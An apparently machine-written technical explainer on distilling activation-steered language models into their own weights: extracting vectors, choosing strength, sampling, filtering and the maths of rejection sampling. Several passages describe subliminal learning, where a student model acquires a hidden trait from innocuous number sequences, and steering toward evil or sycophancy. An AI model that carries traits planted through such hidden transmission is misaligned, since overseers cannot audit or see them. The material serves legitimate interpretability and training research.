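# Distilling a steered language model into its own weights

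## The method in outline

A language model continues text in a way that depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Engineers can change its behaviour without changing the weights. In activation steering, code adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. This shifts the tone, topic or character of the answers for as long as the code stays in place. Distillation makes the shift last by training an unsteered copy of the same model on text that the steered model wrote.

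Suppose the developer wants a cheerful assistant and already has a vector that produces cheerfulness. A user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. The ordinary model lists cold water, salt and detergent. With the vector on, it lists the same three things and adds that the shirt will be ready for the next party. The developer collects several thousand such answers and discards any that steering has garbled. The developer then trains a fresh copy of the original model, without the vector, to give the remaining answers to the same questions. If the training works, the copy answers cheerfully without the vector, even on topics that no training question mentioned, such as train times and tax forms.

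Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, with a "happiness" vector and trained copies of the model on the output. Their steered model wrote sequences of numbers rather than cheerful answers, which limits what the result can show about the wine-stain case.

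### The terms

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and starts again. Training pushes up the probability of the tokens that actually occur in some body of text. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on weighting the data behind steering vectors, gives the usual loss for a text of T tokens, with θ standing for the weights:

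L = − Σ log p(tⱼ | t₍<ⱼ₎; θ), summed over j = 1 … T

A token adds 0.69 to this sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training with the same loss on chosen answers. Each answer follows its prompt, and normally only the answer's tokens count towards the loss.

The model predicts the next token by passing a vector for the current token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it has 3,584 entries and passes through 28 layers. Its values on a given text are the model's activations.

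A steering vector v is a fixed direction with the same number of entries. Steering replaces the residual stream h at a chosen layer by

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength, and the remaining layers carry on from h′ as if nothing had happened. The vector stays the same from one token to the next, but its effect does not: as Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, point out, the change in the output depends on the current activations and on what the later layers do with them. This is why a happiness vector can yield a cheerful answer about wine and a different cheerful answer about tax, instead of the same few happy words each time.

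Fine-tuning can alter every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, alters far fewer numbers. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains an addition BA, the product of one tall thin matrix and one short wide one. A square matrix with 3,584 rows has about 12.8 million entries; a LoRA of rank 8 on that matrix has 57,344. Once training ends, the developer can add BA into W and have a model of the original size and shape. (Papers write LoRA's scaling factor as α too. It has nothing to do with steering strength.)

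In distillation a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Here both begin as the same reference model, the original with neither steering nor new training. The steered teacher is the reference model plus the vector. The student is a copy of the reference model whose weights change and which never runs with the vector. For a prompt x and an answer y, the aim is

P_student(y | x) ≈ P_reference(y | x; αv)

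The usual measure of how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P is the KL divergence, Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), which is zero when the two are equal. A developer can move the student closer to the teacher by SFT on text the teacher generated, or by training it to match the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher provides target probabilities at each token, so the training covers the kind of text the student produces.

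### The procedure

The method that the cheerful assistant illustrates is the plain one, SFT on filtered samples. It has six steps.

1. Obtain a vector. Input: the reference model and two sets of prompts that differ in the trait. Output: the vector v, typically the difference between the average activations on the two sets.
2. Choose the layer and the strength. Input: v and some trial questions. Output: a layer and a value of α, which complete the steered teacher. With too small an α the answers stay ordinary, and with too large a one they fall apart.
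3. Sample answers. Input: the steered teacher and a set of prompts, none of which asks for the trait. Output: pairs of prompt and answer.
4. Filter. Input: the pairs and a judge, usually another language model, that gives each answer a coherence score from 0 to 100. Output: the pairs above a threshold. The share that passes is the acceptance rate.
5. Fine-tune. Input: a fresh copy of the reference model, with the vector off, and the surviving pairs. Output: the student, either as a full set of weights or as a LoRA.
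6. Test without the vector. Input: the student and questions that were not in the training set. Output: a trait score, again a judge's rating from 0 to 100, and a coherence score, to set beside those of the reference model and the steered teacher.

The work is modest in scale by the standards of the field. For each vector, Blank and colleagues generated 100,000 number sequences, then trained rank-8 LoRAs for ten passes over the data. They added the happiness vector at layer 16 with a strength of 40. They estimate that all the experiments in their paper, including these, would take about ten hours on four H100 GPUs.

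Two details matter most. First, the prompts in step 3 contain no request for cheerfulness. If they began with an instruction to be cheerful, the student could learn to be cheerful only when instructed. Without such a cue, the loss can fall only if the weights themselves make cheerful tokens more likely. Second, the vector has to be off in step 5. With it on, the cheerful answers would already be probable, and training would change the weights much less.

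### Why distil, and why not

The obvious reason to distil is that steering is awkward to run. *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* (2025), a write-up of one person's weekend project, points out that steering means modifying the forward pass, the computation from input to next token, every time anyone wants the steered behaviour. It also lists run-time overhead as a drawback, which seems overstated, since adding 3,584 numbers per token is very little extra work for a seven-billion-weight model. The main benefit of distilling is that the result is easier to serve. Fast serving software is built for standard models, and a hosting company that accepts a file of weights may offer no way to change the activations at layer 16. A student with its LoRA merged in is a standard model, so anybody who can serve the original can serve it too.

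A student is also easier to distribute than a steered model. A developer who publishes a steered model has to include the vector, the layer, the strength and the code that applies them, and the trait appears only if users run all of it. A student's weights already contain the trait. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, see a use for this in alignment, because a developer can put the wanted behaviour into the weights before release. They study embedded steering, which edits the weights directly instead of training on samples, but the same argument applies to a student.

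A developer who distills a steered model loses an easy way to adjust the strength of the trait. An operator of a steered model can halve α for one customer, set it to zero for the next request, or make it negative to steer away from cheerfulness. A student is roughly as cheerful as its teacher was in the training answers, and changing that strength takes another round of sampling, filtering and training. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses reversibility as one of its criteria for comparing ways to adapt a model, and classes full fine-tuning as hard to reverse and both steering and LoRA as easy. A developer who keeps the LoRA in a separate file can leave it out or scale it down, but someone who downloads only the merged weights can't. Even with a separate file, halving the LoRA's scale isn't guaranteed to have the same effect as halving the steering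 strength.

The method also has smaller drawbacks. Distillation makes the trait harder to audit, because it replaces a readable vector in the serving code with slight, unlabeled changes to a great many weights. The student imitates all of the teacher's text, including any errors and habits of length or phrasing that the vector introduced along with the cheerfulness and the filter missed. The student may also not match the teacher exactly. *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* gives figures for this shortfall, but they are hard to rely on because four of the six trait scores in its comparison of layers have their digits in counting order (23.456, 56.789, 78.901 and 67.890), which is unusual for measured values.

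### Where the method comes from

Distillation is the older of the method's two parts. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the probabilities that a large network, or a group of networks, assigns to each possible output. The purpose was compression, which meant keeping much of the large network's skill in a network that needs a fraction of the computation to run.

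Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic turned the idea to another purpose in 2021. In their context distillation the teacher and the student are the same model, and the only difference between them is that the teacher sees a long prompt describing good behaviour. The student learns to behave as if the prompt were there. The pattern is still in use. In *SteerDistill* (2026), which concerns agents whose weights engineers have compressed to lower precision, a frozen snapshot of the student reads a piece of written guidance, the learner does not, and training reduces the KL divergence between their predictions. ("Steering" in that title means prompting. No vector is involved.)

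Activation steering has a separate history. By 2016, researchers had found that moving an image generator's internal state in a certain direction could add a smile to a face. Early methods for text needed either a trained classifier to adjust the activations or a new optimisation for every vector. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that subtracting one set of activations from another could be enough. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it continued some other text. A wedding vector made the same way raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. They describe such vectors as "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a layer adds to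 its output whatever the input. Ordinary biases are weights, and this suggests that weights might hold the same effect.

The method is context distillation with a steering vector in place of the prompt. Several groups have developed versions of it, under different names and with different training signals. Blank and colleagues use "steering vector distillation" mainly as the name of a phenomenon, in which a student trained on a steered teacher's output comes to behave as if it were steered. The weekend project's "persona vector distillation" trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary, unfiltered answers from the teacher. Lu and colleagues' activation-conditioned self-distillation is on-policy, and its vector represents reaching a correct answer within a token budget rather than a personality. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also work on-policy in *Steering the Teacher*.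 Their teacher sees the worked solution to each maths problem, and they steer it to stop it from citing a solution the student cannot see.

Among less closely related work, the Alignment Forum post *representation tuning* covers fine-tuning an honesty vector into or out of a model, in one version with a loss that acts directly on the activations. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) groups this kind of work by whether the training targets desired activations, desired outputs or both. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) use text sampled from steered models in eleven languages to train a separate and much smaller classifier, so no trait has to transfer from a model to its own copy.

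No single paper defines the method, and none of these works carries out all six steps on ordinary answers. Blank and colleagues come closest in how they train, fine-tuning a copy of the reference model on filtered samples from a steered teacher. They were investigating subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that show no visible sign of it. In the standard demonstration, a teacher instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls. Their filter removes anything that hints at the trait, whereas the developer of a cheerful assistant would use the filter in step 4 to remove only garbled text and keep the cheerfulness. The developer's task should be easier, since every training answer openly shows the trait, but this is an inference from experiments on numbers rather than a measurement on answers.

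## Building the steered teacher

The student learns only from the teacher's text, so the developer's choices in the first three steps of the procedure largely determine what the student can learn.

### Extracting the vector

Much recent work gets its vectors from a pipeline that Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2025 as *Persona Vectors*. From a plain description of a trait, such as cheerfulness, a language model writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions placed before the user's first message. Each pair has one prompt for cheerfulness and one for a flat or gloomy manner. The language model also writes questions whose answers could show the trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual size as 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, or 200 answers.

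A judge model then rates the answers, since a model doesn't always do what its system prompt asks. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair of answers only if the one that should show the trait scores at least 50 out of 100 and the other scores below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50. This check covers only the answers used to build the vector, so the developer still has to filter the training answers later.

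Next the model reads each surviving answer again while code records the residual stream at every layer. *Neural Transparency* (2025) spells out the order of the arithmetic: average over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers on each side, then subtract. For layer ℓ this gives

v_ℓ = (1/|D⁺|) Σ_{x ∈ D⁺} h_ℓ(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ_{x ∈ D⁻} h_ℓ(x)

where D⁺ and D⁻ are the answers with and without the trait, and h_ℓ(x) is the mean residual stream at layer ℓ over the tokens of answer x. Both sides answer the same questions, so whatever the activations encode about wine or tax mostly cancels. Anything else that goes along with the cheerful prompts stays in, such as longer answers or more exclamation marks.

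The exact wording of the prompts seems to matter little. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors from prompts written by a one-billion-weight model scored 8.93 on a personality benchmark. Vectors from a seven-billion-weight model's prompts scored 9.28, and plain prompting scored 8.39. The subtraction isn't essential either. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations and used its direction as the vector. The cosine similarity between that direction and the mean difference, where 1 means the same direction, averaged at least 0.94 in three of their four cases and 0.80 in the fourth, honesty in Qwen3.6-27B.

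The number of answers matters more than the distance between the two sets. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found that vectors built from larger sets of answers allowed stronger steering before the text collapsed, though they plot this only for a vegan persona. Across 50 behaviours, the distance between the sets had almost no correlation with the steered trait score (−0.045).

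A developer can also obtain a vector by training it. The weights stay frozen, the entries of v are the only numbers that change, and training looks for the v that makes a given set of target answers most likely:

v* = argmin_v − Σ log p(y | x; v)

This is supervised fine-tuning with a few thousand trainable numbers. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) uses a version of this that trains on pairs of tutors' replies, one preferred over the other. It learns one shared direction and a coefficient for each tutor by comparing how likely each reply is with and without the vector.

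Making a vector by subtraction requires no training, but the model must be able to produce the trait when prompted to. A trained vector requires example answers, which can come from any source, including people. Training adjusts the vector to make those examples more likely, so it can also pick up their topics and recurring phrases. With few examples, the vector may capture the examples better than the trait.

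### Layer, strength and position

The extraction yields one vector per layer, but most developers steer at a single layer near the middle of the model. The best layer varies by model and trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. When Herbster and colleagues swept all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, honesty peaked at layer 26 and compassion at layer 29. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through the model for every trait. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) instead builds its teacher by adding the same vector at every layer except the first two and the last two.

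The steering strengths (α) in these papers are hard to compare because the activations shift by αv, and the vectors differ in length. Herbster and colleagues rescale their vectors so that α = 1 shifts the activations by the distance between the averages of the two sets. Zeng and colleagues use strengths up to 2.5, and Bas and Novak go up to 20. Blank and colleagues use 40 for their happiness vector, but that doesn't necessarily shift the activations further than the smaller values in the other papers.

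Too much strength spoils the text, and Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a theory of why. In their simplified model, steering multiplies the probability of each candidate token z by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially:

p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(α M(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts that carry the concept, minus its average after contexts that don't. As α increases, log p_α(z) changes at the rate M(z) − M̄(α), where M̄(α) is the mean of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This mean increases with α. If the concept is cheerfulness, a fairly cheerful word therefore gains probability until the mean exceeds its M, then loses it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining, and their combined probability approaches 1 as α grows.

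In a range between the two extremes, cheerful words are likely and enough other words remain to make sentences. The theory deals with one next token at a time and assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept. No real vocabulary satisfies that assumption, but the authors report that the theory's predictions held in experiments on eleven language models. One of these predictions is that the α at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so no single α suits every prompt. This matters for training data because a developer who uses one value throughout will oversteer some answers and understeer others.

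The code can add the vector while the model reads the prompt, while it writes the answer, or both. Steering only the prompt affects the answer indirectly, because later tokens attend to the altered positions, and the effect may fade in a long answer. Herbster and colleagues compared steering every token with steering only the response, using system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, which the steering had to counteract. With a fixed vector, steering every token raised the honesty score from 24 to 75 and the compassion score from 25 to 78. Steering only the response raised them to 38 and 62, but coherence was a few points better. The gap is probably smaller for a cheerful assistant, because a question about red wine contains no instruction for the vector to overcome.

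*VERS* (2026) is a useful comparison because its steered model writes ordinary reasoning about maths problems as training data for student models. It steers at layer 26 with a strength of 0.75 and a delay of 256, which presumably leaves the first 256 tokens of each answer unsteered.

### Questions and sampling

The training prompts need not resemble the questions used to build the vector. Zeng and colleagues wrote 40 questions per trait to bring out that trait, which makes it easy to measure. A student trained only on such questions might learn, for example, to be cheerful only when the subject invites it. Varied everyday questions are safer for a trait that should appear everywhere. *VERS* covered one subject and started with two steered solutions to each of 6,588 training questions from the MATH collection.

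Temperature and top-p control how the teacher draws each token. The sampler divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Top-p sampling, as *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) describes it, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds p and masks out the rest.

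Suppose the steered teacher is starting the last sentence of its wine-stain answer. It gives "The" a probability of 0.55, "If" 0.25, "Your" 0.12 and "Happy" 0.08. With top-p at 0.9, the sampler keeps the first three tokens, which total 0.92, and rescales them to 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. "Happy" therefore never appears in this position in the training data. If the temperature is also lowered to 0.6, only "The" (0.79) and "If" (0.21) remain. Herbster and colleagues generated their answers with this temperature and top-p, whereas Zeng and colleagues drew multiple samples at a temperature of 1 with no truncation.

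A student trained on truncated samples imitates the truncated distribution rather than the teacher's own. This can weaken an already weak trait, because truncation may remove "Happy" even after steering has made it eight times more likely. But truncation also removes very unlikely tokens, and just one of those can ruin a steered answer.

Work on unsteered teachers suggests that these settings matter even without steering. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) trained the same small student on 50,000 maths answers sampled at a low temperature and on another 50,000 at a high one. Low-temperature answers cover few of the teacher's ways of solving a problem, while high-temperature answers cover more but add rare and noisy samples. Doubling the number of high-temperature answers didn't bring a proportional gain.

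*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) uses the same model as teacher and student. Training the model on its own samples improved its performance at code by 1.4 to 5.4 percentage points across six top-p settings. It improved even when trained on poor samples drawn at a temperature of 2. Sampling and retraining can therefore change a model without a steering vector. To know what the steering contributed, a developer needs a second student, trained on unsteered answers drawn with the same sampling settings.

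### How strength damages coherence

Bas and Novak ran the broadest comparison of steering with prompting. They extracted vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including deception, punctuation habits and personas such as a pirate and Marie Curie. They steered at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. As the strength increased, the trait score rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence fell from the start. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with a prompt asking for the behaviour. Relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

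The average coherence of 49.3 that Bas and Novak report is a poor predictor of a well-tuned teacher's coherence, though a score that low would be a problem for anyone who needs thousands of clean answers. The paper doesn't give the steering strength behind the average, so it may include settings that no developer would choose. Bas and Novak also tested only one layer, and they report a total of 2,000 examples, although 200 for each of 50 behaviours would be 10,000. Herbster and colleagues report coherence between 87 and 95 for their best settings with all tokens steered. However, they used a much larger model and looked for settings that kept at least 90% of the unsteered coherence, so their high scores partly reflect how they chose the settings.

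The direction of steering also affects how coherent the answers are. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards and away from six traits, including humour, passion and sycophancy. For each trait, they scored 200 answers and averaged the results over five runs. Coherence fell in both directions, but it collapsed at smaller steering strengths and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed one. They attribute this to amplification pushing the model away from the text it normally produces. If so, a developer should get more usable answers when distilling a bad habit out of a model than when distilling a new personality into it.

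Standard benchmarks can miss the damage. In the same experiments, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the written answers were badly degraded. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, didn't reliably track this degradation either. The developer therefore has to choose α by reading or judging full answers.

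### Steering fewer heads or fewer tokens

Izawa and colleagues suspect that the residual stream is the wrong place to intervene. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. All of these write to the residual stream, so a vector taken from it carries knowledge and other material along with the trait. They computed a separate vector for each head and ranked the heads by their contribution to the overall trait direction. In each model, the same three heads, all in one layer, ranked highest for all six traits: heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 in the Qwen model, and heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 in the Llama model.

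Steering only those heads usually gave a better trade-off between trait strength and coherence. Each method was measured by the best trait score it could reach while meeting a minimum coherence score, averaged over minimums from 80 upwards. For humour in the Qwen model, this average was 60.7 for steering the three heads and 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. Across the six traits, each amplified and suppressed, steering the heads did better in 11 of 12 comparisons in the Qwen model and 9 of 12 in the Llama model. The Llama exceptions came from amplifying the safety-related traits, where steering the residual stream just after attention did better. Two larger models with other designs also had such heads, but they were spread over several layers, so a developer would have to search for them again in each new model.

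Herbster and colleagues instead restrict which tokens they steer. Let ρ be the position of a token's activation along the trait direction v̂ (a vector of length one), and let m be the classifier's boundary between the two sets. Tokens with ρ ≥ m already show the trait well enough, so the code leaves them alone. For the others there are two rules:

- Steer to target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂. This moves the token to a fixed point s among the examples that show the trait, or beyond them.
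- Steer to mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂. With α = 1 this reflects the token across the boundary, and a token just short of the boundary barely moves.

The table gives their results for single answers from Llama-3.3-70B, with the vector applied to prompt and response alike.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
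| Malicious system prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, every token steered equally | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious prompt, steer to target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious prompt, steer to mirror | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

The selective rules made single answers modestly more coherent, but gave no improvement when steering for honesty. They helped more in long conversations, where steering every token equally produced the most repetition, and on general benchmarks, where equal steering lowered the scores on all three tested. Selection only helps if neutral text falls on the right side of the boundary. For honesty in the Llama model, much of it didn't, and steering to target then reduced some of the model's general ability. Cheerfulness could have the same problem, since a plain sentence about cold water and salt may well count as not cheerful enough.

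Either method makes a model more complicated to serve. This hardly matters in distillation, because the teacher runs only while it generates the training data. A developer can therefore use a more complicated teacher than they would want to deploy.

### Which traits respond

Some traits give the developer little to work with however good the settings. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, covering general manner, clinical conversation, primary teaching and work as an agent. For each trait they took a baseline B, the average trait score without steering, and a gain Δ, the average rise in score between α = 0 and α = 2.5 over the layers tested. They then sorted the traits into three classes:

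- natural: B ≥ 70 and Δ ≤ 10, so the model shows the trait anyway;
- steerable: B < 70 and Δ ≥ 10, with the score tending upwards in at least one layer;
- intractable: B < 70 and Δ ≤ 10, or no usable contrast because, for example, the model refuses to write examples of the trait.

In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b the counts were 18, 29 and 5, excluding "evil" because the model would not produce examples of it. The biggest gains were in exaggerated or unwelcome traits such as hyperbole, which rose by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points.

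These classes affect what a student can learn. If a trait is natural, the steered teacher writes much the same answers as the reference model, so training on them changes little. If steering can't evoke the trait at all, the teacher's answers don't show it, and the student can't learn it from them. Optimism, the trait on the list closest to cheerfulness, shows that the margin can be narrow, with a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Strictly, those scores fit none of the three definitions, though Zeng and colleagues count optimism as steerable.

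A developer can check for this quickly by scoring the unsteered model on 20 to 40 questions and noting whether it refuses to write examples. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, this predicted the class correctly for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. By comparison, testing five layers at six strengths took 9.6 hours per trait on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B. The class labels are rough, though, because gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the two models tested, and the study didn't compare its vectors with random ones of the same length. Δ also understates what the best layer can do because it averages over layers.

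Bas and Novak divide traits differently, into dispositions and knowledge. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting the same model. On public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. They argue that a vector can change how a model talks but can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. That seems right for the public figures. The 90.8 is harder to interpret because they compare steering only with prompting, not with the unmodified model, and Llama may be agreeable and conscientious without either.

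Steering a model toward two traits at once can weaken both. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits on Qwen3-8B. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered separately. All 40 pairs consisted of two steerable traits, and none included a natural trait. A developer who wants a student that is both sarcastic and angry may do better to check the combined teacher before sampling training data from it.

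"Intractable" means that the standard extraction failed, though the model may still be able to show the trait. For "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a public variant fine-tuned to be less scrupulous and added it to the original model. The evil score averaged 61.6 at the best layer, with a standard deviation of 44, so some answers were very evil and others hardly at all. In some answers, the model noticed in its written reasoning that it was heading towards harm and changed course. A student trained on those answers would learn to do the same unless the developer filtered them out.

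## Filtering out incoherent samples

Steering makes some answers incoherent even at a well-chosen strength, and a student trained on incoherent answers learns to write them. The developer therefore filters out the teacher's incoherent samples before training. The student then imitates only the accepted answers, whose distribution differs from the teacher's.

### The filters in use

The filter that takes the least compute is a format check, which needs no model. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) trained students on number sequences from steered teachers, keeping a sequence only if it had between 10 and 40 three-digit integers and the same separator throughout. They generated 40,000 samples per teacher and trained each student on 10,000 that passed, though more may have passed. They also used the format to help set the steering strength α, choosing the largest value at which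 the teacher still did the task.

An answer about red wine has no such exact format. Code can still reject answers that stop mid-sentence at the length limit or switch to another alphabet.

Repetition is also easy to detect without a model, and it is a common result of too much steering. At high strengths, Morgulis and Hewitt's vectors made the model repeat one target phrase whatever the prompt. Herbster and colleagues measured repetition in long conversations by counting the share of four-word runs that had appeared in an earlier turn, and the share of sentences whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of an earlier sentence. They did this to evaluate steering, not to select training data, but a developer can apply the same measures within one answer. For example, "Happy to help! Happy to help! Happy to help!" contains six four-word runs, three of which repeat earlier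 ones. Recipes and lists also contain repetition, so the developer should set the threshold using the reference model's answers to the same questions.

Checking answers one at a time will miss repetition across the dataset. If 2,000 accepted answers all end with a remark about the next party, each is fine by itself, but the student will learn to end everything that way. The developer has to count common phrases across the whole accepted set to catch this.

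Most developers use a judge model to detect garbled meaning. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) prints the coherence prompt from the *Persona Vectors* pipeline in full. The judge, a version of GPT-4.1-mini, reads the question and the answer and replies with one number from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means that the text makes no sense and isn't valid English, 50 means that the answer "kind of makes sense but seems a bit confused", and 100 means that the model clearly understood the question and that the answer has no hallucinations or other signs of confusion. The prompt ends by noting that correctness doesn't matter, so a completely wrong answer can still score 100.

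Heyman and Vandeputte discard answers that score below 50. Their answers come from a prompted model and are used to train small steering modules, while the model's own weights stay frozen. As the scale is worded, a threshold of 50 lets in rambling answers, which seems too lenient for a student trained to imitate every token. Izawa and colleagues treat text as coherent enough at 80, although they use this threshold to compare steering methods, not to pick training answers.

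These numbers aren't comparable across judges. Herbster and colleagues' judge rates fluency, structure and grammar, and its definition of coherence excludes hallucination. A fluent description of a stain remover that doesn't exist could score 95 with their judge and much lower with the *Persona Vectors* prompt.

A developer can also filter on the trait score. Heyman and Vandeputte apply the same cut-off of 50 to answers meant to show a trait. They also set the strength of the intervention during training equal to the trait score, so a mildly sycophantic answer trains a weak intervention. A developer who fine-tunes a student could similarly give strongly cheerful answers more weight in the loss.

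Blank and colleagues use a trait judge in reverse, to remove samples that show the trait. In their experiments with prompted teachers, Claude Haiku 4.5 labels each number sequence as flagged or clean, and the researchers discard the flagged ones. For code, they first remove any sample that contains the word "cat", then ask another model to look for subtler references. The developer of a cheerful assistant could use such a judge to filter out a side effect of the cheerful vector, such as flattery.

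### What a filter does to the training distribution

Let p(y | x) be the steered teacher's probability of answer y to prompt x. Let a(x, y) be 1 if the filter accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Sampling from the teacher and keeping only accepted answers gives the distribution

q(y | x) = p(y | x) a(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p(y | x) a(x, y), summed over all answers y

Z(x) is the acceptance rate for that prompt. This is ordinary rejection sampling, and q is the student's new target. Every accepted answer becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/Z(x), and every rejected answer drops to zero. The divergence from the unfiltered teacher follows in one line, because the ratio q/p equals 1/Z(x) wherever q is above zero:

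KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) ln( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) = −ln Z(x)

The acceptance rate alone determines how far the filter moves the target. The filter also moves the target as little as possible while excluding every rejected answer. For any other distribution r that gives probability only to accepted answers, KL(r ‖ p) = KL(r ‖ q) − ln Z(x), which is at least −ln Z(x).

If the judge's scores are random, a(x, y) becomes a probability between 0 and 1. Herbster and colleagues ran their judge at a temperature of 1, so the same answer could score 78 on one run and 83 on the next. The formula for q still holds, and −ln Z(x) becomes an upper bound on the divergence.

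The filter accepts or rejects whole answers, but the student learns one token at a time. Let V be the chance that the teacher's continuation from a given point will pass the filter. The filtered probability of the next token t is then

q(t | text so far) = p(t | text so far) × V(text so far, then t) / V(text so far)

Suppose the teacher begins a sentence with "Rinse" 80% of the time and "Hooray" 20% of the time, and that 90% of continuations from "Rinse" pass the filter but only 30% from "Hooray" do, because "Hooray" often leads to repeated exclamations. Then V before this word is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the filtered probabilities are 0.92 for "Rinse" and 0.08 for "Hooray". The student learns to write "Hooray" less often, even though the text was still coherent when the teacher wrote it. This is useful, but it also makes the student less exuberant than the teacher.

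The student only approximates q. A language model gives every token some probability, so the student can't assign rejected answers zero probability as q does. Filtering can therefore make garbled answers rarer but can't eliminate them.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 answers at a low steering strength and 1,000 at a high one. At the low strength, 950 answers are coherent, and 40% of those are cheerful. At the high strength, only 700 are coherent, but 80% of those are cheerful.

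| | Low strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coherent | 950 | 700 |
| Coherent and cheerful | 380 | 560 |
| Divergence with a coherence filter (nats) | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Divergence with coherence and trait filters (nats) | 0.97 | 0.58 |

Without a filter, the developer would probably have to use the low strength, because three in ten answers at the high strength are incoherent. A coherence filter makes the high strength usable, so the student trains on text that is 80% cheerful instead of 40%. To collect 5,000 accepted answers, the developer needs about 7,100 samples at the high strength, compared with 5,300 at the low one. The divergence of 0.36 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) is −ln 0.7, and it covers a whole answer, not each token. Each surviving answer is 1.43 times as likely as it was under the teacher.

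In the last row, the developer also requires every answer to be cheerful. At the low strength, the two filters together reject 620 answers in 1,000, so they move the target much further from the teacher than they do at the high strength. A developer who steers weakly and then filters heavily is relying on the filter to create the trait. If a trait judge rejects most of the coherent answers, the developer should reconsider the vector or the strength.

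Lowering the steering strength α to make text more coherent can also weaken the trait considerably. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary mean-difference vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. With α set so that coherence averaged 80, the trait score averaged 74.8. When they reduced α until the answers were as coherent as those from a prompted model, the trait score fell to 34.8. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 49.8 to 30.2. Filtering out incoherent samples offers a way to keep the higher α.

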